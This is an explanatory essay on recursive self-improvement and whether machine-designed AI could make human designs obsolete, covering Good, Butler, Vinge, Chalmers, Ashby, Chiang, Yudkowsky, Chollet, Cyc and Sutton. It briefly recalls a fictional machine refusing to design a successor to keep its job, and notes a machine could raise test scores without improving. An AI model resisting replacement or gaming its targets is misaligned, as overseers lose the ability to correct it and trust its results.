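# Could machines designed by machines make human-designed AI obsolete?

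## What is the argument?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work people do with their minds, such as proving theorems, translating or playing chess. Designing machines, including AI, is also work of this kind, and people have done it for most of the field's history. If a machine became better at design than people are, it could presumably design a better machine than any person could, and that machine might design a better one still. This loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) called the runaway rise in ability he expected from it an "intelligence explosion".

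One version of the argument begins with a doubt about human engineers. In steps, it runs:

1. People cannot write a human-like mind directly, because they do not understand their own minds well enough to put one into a program.
2. They can get such a mind without writing it. They might make a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does (an upload, or whole brain emulation). Or they might build a device that can design its own successor, the next AI system in the line.
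3. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a better mind designs better machines, including machines that think.
4. The successor can therefore design a better successor, which can do the same in turn.
5. After enough rounds, designs made by people can no longer compete.

In this argument, a device would take in its builders' intelligence and put out more. It can be called an "intelligence multiplier", and its closest precursor is the "intelligence-amplifier" that the cybernetician Ross Ashby proposed in 1956.

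The rest of the argument could hold even if step 1 were false, because engineers who could write a human-level mind by hand would have started the loop that way. Step 1 explains why anyone would bother with uploads or self-designing devices. Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, because a better design replaces a worse one only if it is affordable to build and run and the people paying for it are willing to rely on it.

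### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of simple arithmetic units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand. The designer chooses the network's architecture before it has learned anything. The architecture is the arrangement of the units, including how many layers there are, which units feed which, and what kind of calculation each one does.

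Training sets the weights. In the most common form, a program gives the network an example, such as a sentence with its next word missing, and measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with the next example. Training uses computing power, or compute, and so does running the finished system or trying out ideas for a new one.

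Even the most thoroughly human design, then, is built around a large set of numbers that no human chose. I. J. Good expected something similar in 1965. He thought the first machine to outdo people would contain an artificial neural network and would learn from experience and from reward and punishment, much as a child does. The network would largely handle the meanings of words, provided its designers had chosen the parameters correctly. "Human-designed AI" here means AI whose architecture, training method and goals people chose, even if the system learned its behaviour. "Machine-designed AI" means AI for which a machine made most of those choices. There is a wide range between the two.

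### Where the argument came from

The idea that machines might reproduce is older than the computer. In *Coningsby*, an 1844 novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, the narrator looks over industrial Manchester and calls machines making machines the "mystery of mysteries". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas in the nineteenth century, follows the theme from Disraeli to Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed Butler's letter *Darwin among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler wrote that we "are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He observed that machinery was already "begetting machinery", but he thought machines that could reproduce without human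 help were a remote prospect. Until then, machines would depend on people to reproduce. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, though it is hard to tell how serious Butler was.

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he argued that other machines had produced all but a few machines. He thought no single machine had to copy itself whole, because a complicated machine was like a city or a society, with many specialised parts sharing the work of reproduction.

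Butler's account has a gap at step 3. His machines make machines, but they do not design better ones. In the 1863 letter, people keep and improve the machines that serve them, and this plays the role that natural selection plays for animals and plants. The economist Alfred Marshall came a little closer in a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. It described a machine of wheels and bands that could learn and might make others like itself. But the offspring would differ by accident and the best suited would last longest, whereas the later argument relies on deliberate design.

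The idea that machines could design better machines dates from the early years of electronic computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) argues that once people have built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would cost many times as much, and from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton only a little more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it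 how it was built, and have it design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but doubted it.

In a 1965 passage that later writers quote, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

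The definition in that passage makes step 3 true by stipulation, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats them at design. It leaves open whether anyone can build the first such machine, and how much better each later one will be. Good addressed the first question in a reply to the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television that there was no sense in building a machine with a man's intelligence when there was an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that if people could build a machine with a man's intelligence at all, doubling the expense would probably buy ultraintelligence, but he gave no calculation for the factor of two.

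Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wide public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from an AI that outdid people, from large computer networks that "wake up", from links between people and computers so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the human brain. By any of these routes, greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities at shorter and shorter intervals. He likened this change to the one between animals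 and humans.

Vinge also described how this might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most people suppose, computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware would then stop improving at some point, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. Vinge thus identified early on what the argument most depends on, which is that machines take over the design work before people can no longer make progress on it.

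### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which premise to reject. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises, in shortened form, are these:

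1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

These premises imply that there will be AI++ before too long. The time limits are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

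He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him leave aside whether an emulated brain would be conscious. For the second premise, he argues that whatever method first produces AI will probably be "extendible", meaning that people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning about machines that design machines.

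Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a lack of interest in doing it could each be a defeater. If the term covered anything that might stop an intelligence explosion, the argument would claim only that an explosion will happen unless something stops it. Under the narrower definition, a hard limit on machine intelligence is not a defeater, but a limit just above the human level would make the third premise false.

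Obstacles could also come from the machines themselves. I. J. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. This did not worry him, because such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

This version is stricter and narrower than the five steps. It has no counterpart to step 1, and it ends with the existence of superintelligence, leaving open whether anyone would still use human-designed AI.

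Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the minds need not become any more intelligent and simply run faster. He traces this second idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a compact version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is

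2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

however many doublings one adds. Now let each generation also be 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. After ten generations, a few hours or days short of the four-year mark, the machines run 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as fast, but they are only 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as intelligent.

If the speed stays fixed, the same ten generations take twenty years and end at the same 2.6. Either explosion can therefore happen without the other. The laws of physics limit both, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are near those limits. Vinge had similarly distinguished speed from intelligence in 1993, when he called a human-level mind that only thinks faster "weakly superhuman".

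### What "obsolete" can mean

The conclusion in step 5 is that human designs can no longer compete. People who call human-designed AI obsolete may mean that human designs are no longer worth using, that human designers are no longer needed, or that people can no longer understand the machines' designs. Good's papers contain all three ideas. He wrote that human intelligence would be left far behind, that human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and, of the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

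Human-made designs could lose their value even if human designers kept their jobs. Machines might come up with every architecture worth training, while people still had to set the goals, run the physical experiments and judge the results. Butler's letter describes a version of this, in which machines surpass humanity but still need it to reproduce.

Human engineers could also become obsolete before the systems they designed. A machine that was no better at design than a good human engineer, but faster and cheaper, would leave the engineer with nothing to do. Its designs would be much like the engineer's own, so the older systems could stay in service for years. A speed explosion with no gain in intelligence would have this result.

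People may be able to follow a machine's design even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Good gave a small example in 1962, when computer programs had begun to prove elementary theorems. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Good counted its proof among those that were better than the programmers would have thought of. The proof is simple enough for a schoolchild to check in a minute. It compares triangle AOB, in which OA equals OB, with the same triangle read backwards as BOA. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal.

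People can also lose track of how a machine works when no machine helped design it. In a note to the same paper, Good suggested that people tend to credit a machine with a "judgement" when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. Today, human designers do not fully understand how a neural network's weights produce its decisions. A machine that people cannot understand is therefore weak evidence that human design is obsolete, and a machine-made design can win on some test without making human-designed ones obsolete.

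Three analogies are meant to make the argument easier to believe, each by supporting a different step. The analogy with engines supports step 3. A person uses a little muscle power to work the controls, and the engine delivers far more power than any person could. The idea is that if people can build a device that multiplies strength, they may be able to build one that multiplies intelligence, and so make a better designer than themselves. The analogy with factories supports step 4. Machines already make most machines, so a line of machines that make their own successors would extend a familiar practice. The comparison between monkeys and humans supports step 5. A modest change in brains went with an enormous difference in ability, and a modest improvement in the design of an artificial mind might likewise put it beyond anything people can design.

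## Can a machine be a better designer than its maker?

Ross Ashby gave the fullest version of the engine analogy in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he asked whether people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human mind. He thought looking for cleverer people would not help much, because few have an IQ above 150 and the tests had found nobody above 200. The Romans had met the same difficulty with muscle power. They might have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the breakthrough came only when James Watt and other engineers turned to the power available in nature.

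Ashby wrote that a workman of the 1950s had a thousand horsepower at his disposal, though his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one horsepower. Applying that ratio of 10,000 to 1 to an average IQ of 100 gives an IQ of a million. The figure is rhetorical, since IQ ranks people against one another and has no unit to multiply.

Ashby chose selection as the measurable quantity that an intelligence-amplifier would amplify. Getting an answer means selecting it from all the possible answers, and producing those possibilities is the easy part. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. With 50 signs to choose from at each place, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits can encode the equation. Ashby estimated that the left and right movements of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce those 73 digits more than 100,000 times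 a second, but they produce the wrong equations just as often. A child who learns mathematics becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, leaving out the wrong ones.

### How a small choice can control a large one

Ashby then took up an obvious objection, that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select and so can presumably do no more than the designer. He wrote that a medieval engineer, thinking of levers and pulleys, might similarly have said that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker can keep every wheel in a factory turning by shovelling coal into a furnace, where it burns and raises steam to drive the wheels. Energy is conserved both when the stoker lifts the coal and when the coal drives the wheels. The output far exceeds his effort because most of the energy was already in the coal, and how much it holds has little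 to do with the work of lifting it.

Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener can pick a sieve, which then picks out the stones. Ashby measures the size of a selection in bits as log₂ N, where N is the number of equally likely possibilities. In his example, he wants to telephone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, so choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Both have selected the same plumber, but Ashby's one-bit selection led to his secretary's much larger one.

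For a hard problem, the designer would specify what counts as a solution, and the machine would find one. Ashby imagined asking for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Finding an arrangement that meets these conditions takes far more selection than naming them.

Ashby called his method "selection by equilibrium". The designer connects the system that has the problem, here the economy, to a solver so that each affects the other. The designer builds the solver so that it can come to rest only when the economy meets the conditions. Until then, the solver keeps disturbing the economy with random changes. The pair can settle only when both parts are at rest, so if it settles at all, it has found a solution, which the designer didn't need to know in advance.

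A small machine called the homeostat already worked this way. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and it was built to keep four needles steady at the centre. A bystander could set the connections at random. If the needles drifted, the machine tried new settings from a table of random numbers until they were steady again. It had about 300,000 combinations available, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which ones would steady the needles.

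None of this guarantees an answer within anyone's lifetime. Suppose a solution has a thousand components and each could take a hundred values. Testing every combination at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and testing a million every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸¹. But if the solver can settle each component separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. Most real problems fall between these extremes. Past knowledge shortens the search, and so does any smooth relation between a design and its performance, because a near miss then shows where to look next. Searching a model can also be faster than searching the real thing. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Ashby expected social and economic problems to break into parts fairly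 well, but admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace raised a version of the objection about designers in 1843, in notes to her translation of a paper on Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer (Menabrea and Lovelace, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*). In Note G she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow an analysis but could not anticipate a truth.

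Lovelace's point about orders can be true without limiting what the machine achieves. People often know how to order a search without knowing what it will find. The homeostat's builder knew how to make it change its settings until the needles were steady, and this was enough to get settings that nobody had foreseen. Lovelace herself thought the engine would indirectly give people new knowledge. She wrote in the same note that people would have to rearrange the formulas of a science to suit the machine, which would show the subject in a new light.

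Ashby's 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* connects the question with the Argument from Design, which infers the existence of God from the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. According to Roger Conant, who edited a collection of Ashby's papers in 1981, Ashby's answer is that a machine can show more design than that if its designer makes it use information from its own experience. The extra design comes from the environment, which is in effect the machine's second designer.

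Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates this with two ways to program chess. If the programmer lists all the good moves, the computer can play no better than the programmer. If the computer works out alternatives, remembers which ones succeeded and decides faster and better than the programmer could, it will eventually outplay the programmer. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play far better than Samuel did, and chess and Go programs have since surpassed all human players. Lovelace's objection therefore fails as a general limit on what machines can do. But these programs do not show that a machine can be a better designer, because none of them designs game-playing programs.

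### What plays the part of the coal?

A steam engine draws on a store of energy that nobody had to put there. If an intelligence-amplifier works in the same way, it must also draw on a store of something. Random variation supplies all the possibilities in Ashby's design, but it is a poor candidate for that store because the air supplies possibilities just as freely.

In the telephone example, the store is the directory. Somebody compiled it, and without it the secretary could only guess. The homeostat's needles do the same job by showing after each trial whether the new settings work. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby stated the general rule that brains and computers alike can select better than chance only as a result of information they have received and processed.

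To design better machines, a machine needs information about what works, as well as energy and compute to collect and use it. Today's AI has the same need. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI models had so far improved only with outside input, such as training data. Much of that data is text, which already reflects a great deal of selection by people.

Unlike coal, information is not used up when it is used, so the same library can train many systems. But each source contains only so much. A telephone directory, for example, doesn't show which plumbers do good work. To learn that, someone has to hire a few and check their work.

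Such trials vary widely in the time and resources they need. A Go program can play against itself, and the winner is clear as soon as the game ends. To find out whether a new way of building AI is better, researchers usually have to build a system that way and test it. Ashby's 100,000 trials took about a day at one trial a second, but would take about 274 years at one trial a day. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as Ashby's models did, but only to the extent that their results also hold for the large ones.

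### Fixed gain and feedback

A stronger stoker may shovel coal faster, but that does not improve the engine or increase its gain. The argument about AI, by contrast, depends on using each machine's output as input to produce a still better machine.

The secretary example shows why a large gain is not enough. Her directory has only 50,000 numbers, so no instruction can get more than 15.6 bits out of it. If she could multiply any selection by 15.6, feeding those 15.6 bits back in would give 15.6 × 15.6 ≈ 243 bits, enough to pick one item out of about 10⁷³. To get more than 15.6 bits, she would need a bigger directory or a different way of finding plumbers.

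The loop that Good described would change the machine doing the designing. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who write that a machine improving itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving". In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) contrasts this with the computer mouse, which Douglas Engelbart invented. A mouse might make people 10 per cent better at some kinds of work, but little of that gain goes into making better mice, and people still have to do most of the inventing. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he would have been cleverer when he made his next invention.

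In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) described a program that can be used to improve itself but soon stops getting better. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer has a slow compiler, C1, and writes the code for a better one. C1 translates this code into a working compiler, C2, which produces fast programs but runs slowly itself because C1 translated it. The programmer then has C2 translate the same code again, and the result, C3, both runs fast and produces fast programs. Another round would only produce another C3, because all the ideas in C3 were already in the code the programmer wrote.

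Yudkowsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, had used the same example thirteen years earlier. He pointed out that an optimising compiler makes a program faster without changing what the program does, so a compiler that improves itself gets no better at improving things. He then considered an exception. Some compilers might run out of time before they have tried every improvement they know, and a faster copy could try more of them. Suppose that the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and that the improvement it finds is proportional to the work it can do in the time allowed. If the original speed is 1 and sₙ is the speed after n rounds, then

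sₙ₊₁ = 1 + 0.2 sₙ.

The speeds are 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on, approaching 1.25, the solution of s = 1 + 0.2s. Although each round's output becomes the next round's input, the compiler never becomes more than 25 per cent faster, because each round adds only a fifth as much speed as the previous one.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, worked with rules of thumb, some of which proposed new rules, and it could revise those as well. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before, and Lenat also applied it to chip design. But its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and it stalled even though Lenat helped to prune its rules. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of the abstract knowledge that lets people skip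 most of a search. That is plausible, though one program cannot confirm it. EURISKO shows that a program can stall even when it can rewrite the rules by which it improves itself, but its failure is weak evidence about current AI models, which know far more about programming and mathematics than its rules contained.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* responds to Chiang's doubt that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to make someone with an IQ of 350. It argues that a step from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that fifty such steps would reach 350. This works only if the steps don't shrink, as the compiler's did. The essay also points out that more compute makes AI more capable even when nobody understands the resulting network. But compute is an input, like fuel, and somebody has to supply it.

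*Until Its Time Comes* has a better answer, which is that AI systems constantly take in data from people and from the world. Chiang's compiler learns nothing between rounds, but an AI system that designs a successor, tests it and studies the results has new information for the next design. The compiler example therefore rules out endless improvement by a program that learns nothing new, but leaves open how far a program that runs experiments could improve.

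### From solving problems to designing solvers

Ashby distinguished his own problem, designing and building the solving machine, from the problem he wanted the machine to solve. His amplifier would surpass its maker only at the machine's problem. The argument about successors requires the machine to surpass its maker at designing and building machines too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction when it defines recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than better performance at its tasks.

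Ashby's scheme allows this. The solver could search through designs for solvers instead of arrangements of the economy. But it would need a test for when to stop, and it is hard to say how to test for a better designer. Speed is easy to measure, but a designer's quality shows only in what it designs. If those designs are themselves designers, it may take several generations to judge. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about models that train on text from earlier models. Producing more text does not define what would make a successor better, and a successor that has diverged from its predecessor has not necessarily improved.

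Chiang had made the related point that it is hard to optimise a program when nobody knows what inputs it will get or what a correct response looks like. *Until Its Time Comes* answers that people tell neural networks exactly what to optimise for. They do, but people still have to choose the target. If the target is a set of test scores, a machine could become very good at raising the scores without becoming a better designer.

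François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, doubts that machines will surpass their makers at design. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet (2017) observed that no intelligent entity we know of "has ever designed anything smarter than itself". He argued that civilisation, rather than any single brain, designs AI over long periods, using books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people. In his view, a superhuman AI made this way would be no more able to make a greater AI than any of us. It would contribute to civilisation's work, and progress would continue at about the same pace. On the AI Podcast, he said that systems can improve themselves, but that speeding up one part of a system usually turns another into the bottleneck.

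In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that Chollet must assume that no single agent can get much further on a problem if civilisation has already put great effort into it. This general premise is false for Go, where a program that started from scratch surpassed all human play after three days of playing against itself. Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different. One possible reason is that a program can use the rules of Go to score any finished game instantly, while no such rule exists for scoring an AI design. Yudkowsky's example refutes the general premise, but it does not show that AI design is like Go.

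Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, and they had computers to work on but could do no new physical experiments, progress might be fifty times as fast. No data supports that number, but Chollet's claim implies that progress would hardly speed up at all, which is difficult to believe.

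Chollet's historical observation is also less secure than it was in 2017. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it circular to argue that something cannot happen because it has not happened yet. The essay adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus already surpasses, by many measures, each member of the team that built it. Few of them could write an essay on Chaucer, pass the law-school admission test and write better code than 95 per cent of software engineers.

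Breadth of this kind is still different from skill at design, and Chollet could fairly reply that a team made the model, so the model has to design better than the whole team, not just better than each engineer. However, large groups do not always make good use of their members. Yudkowsky cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Copies of an AI system might work together better than people do, and they could use the same books, computers and published science that Chollet credits with most of civilisation's intelligence. The fair comparison is therefore whether a group of people or a group of machines with the same resources would design the better successor.

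## Can people program a human-like mind directly?

Before machines can take over the design of machines, someone has to make the first one that is good enough at it. Step 1 of the argument holds that people cannot do this by writing out a mind as a program. Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed testing a machine by whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, and thought a machine could do well in his test with 10⁹, half the figure he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

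60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

This allows for no days off and, as Turing noted, no discarded work. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

Governments have paid for projects that took more than three thousand years of labour. But the estimate also assumes that the sixty people know what to write, which is harder to achieve than funding their work.

### Knowledge that people do not notice

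Turing discussed a related objection, that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but no rule for when a fault lights both at once. Turing agreed that a complete rulebook was impossible, but denied that people are therefore not machines. Laws of nature may govern everything a person does, even if the person follows no rules that anyone could write down. The objection therefore does not rule out a thinking machine, but programmers cannot get the program by asking people how they think.

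Watching people from outside may not help much either. Turing put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

By the 1980s, programs that imitated conscious reasoning could prove geometry theorems and diagnose diseases about as well as trained people. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, pointed out that these programs had no common sense about their subjects. A medical program given the symptoms of a broken-down car would probably prescribe an antibiotic, because its programmers had included what doctors know about infections but not the fact that cars don't get them.

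### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO had stalled, set out in 1984 to write down this missing knowledge. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what his team entered: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Lenat would have preferred a program that learned such things by reading, but he thought reading depended on already knowing them. For example, in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, while a program with a little knowledge of police and demonstrators could settle them easily. He therefore planned to "prime the pump" with a million hand-written statements so that the program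 could start learning for itself in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd began the work "knowing we had little chance of success".

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the Cyc team found common-sense knowledge to encode. Someone would look through a random piece of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense, as in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know whose head it is because horses have heads and barns do not. The team member would write this down, generalise it as far as possible (animals have heads), and translate it into formal logic. A good generalisation saved a great deal of work. Writing separate rules to distinguish the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as that a moose is not a mouse, would have taken about a hundred million rules. The team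 instead linked Cyc to the Linnaean classification and added one rule saying that two groups have no members in common unless one falls inside the other.

By 1995 the project had taken 100 person-years of labour and produced about a million statements. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of Turing's estimate for programming a whole mind, and the database held tens of millions of statements. When the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell.

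The Cyc team had to extract people's methods of thinking by hand, as well as their knowledge. Cyc had a theorem prover that could in principle work on any question, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row ran out of time. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. When it was too slow at a new task, the engineers showed human experts its chain of reasoning and asked how they avoided such a long one.

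Cyc went on the market after 31 years of development, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* recounts that organisations including the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic asked for its help with problems ranging from terrorism to untidy databases. But Cyc never learned the way Lenat had planned. In 2023, people were still checking every statement by hand before it was added. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

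Lenat and Marcus defend the approach on other grounds. Cyc can show every step behind an answer and the source of every fact it used, whereas the language models of 2023 produced text that was plausible but often wrong. In their example, ChatGPT produced the answer that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that someone still has to get machines to reason about common sense, whether or not Cyc is the way to do it. That may be so, but the belief that had made writing knowledge by hand seem unavoidable turned out to be false. Models that learn from the statistics of text now routinely identify who "they" refers to in sentences like Lenat's.

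### Teaching instead of writing

Turing proposed a faster method, which was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can usually think of a change that might fix it.

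Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach too slowly, since each one carries so little information. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. The teacher would need another channel, such as a language for giving instructions. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

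Today's developers also divide the work between a learner and its education. They write the architecture, choose a training objective (the score that training improves) and decide how to collect and filter the data. Training produces the rest. A language model mainly learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This avoids the trouble with "Casabianca", because the text supplies the right answer at every token.

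DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a model with public weights, has far more learned numbers than lines of code. The Chinese company lists 1.6 trillion parameters for it, nearly all of them weights, and the model uses 49 billion of them for each token. The main file of code that defines the model has 827 lines, according to lzwjava's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Architecture and Code Overview*. That makes about 1.9 billion learned numbers per line. This ratio somewhat overstates the role of training, because the file is for running the model, and DeepSeek needed a lot more code to train it and prepare its data. But if all that code came to a million lines, there would still be 1.6 million learned numbers per line. AI coding tools may also have written some of the lines, which would make the human share even smaller.

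Sixty people working at Turing's rate would need about 73,000 years to write V4 Pro out by hand, counting each weight as a single digit. This shows how much of the work people no longer have to do. It doesn't prove that a mind needs so many numbers, since a trained network may use thousands of weights for something a programmer could write in one line. V4 Pro isn't the largest open model. Kimi (2026) reports that its K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

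People at DeepSeek still decided how to train V4 Pro. They trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. They then trained separate specialists for different fields, partly on examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. Finally, they combined the specialists' skills in one model. Automated methods for choosing architectures had not removed the need for such decisions. V4 Pro is therefore human-designed AI, even though people wrote only a tiny part of it.

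### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that throughout the history of AI, researchers have kept building their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress levels off, and a method that makes better use of cheap computing power overtakes theirs. In 1997 a program that relied on large-scale search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes.

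Sutton's explanation is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. All his examples are cases where methods that relied on computing power won, and none of them is a whole mind. Still, Cyc fits the pattern well, and hand-written knowledge has had no comparable success.

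Language models became the dominant kind of AI after the essay appeared, and it is less clear that they fit its argument. Their abilities come from enormous amounts of computing, but also of human writing. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, from ICLR Blogposts, argues that scaling up has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. A Go program can generate its own games, whereas somebody has to write each text. The post also compares choosing training data to suit a particular test with the old practice of writing patterns by hand.

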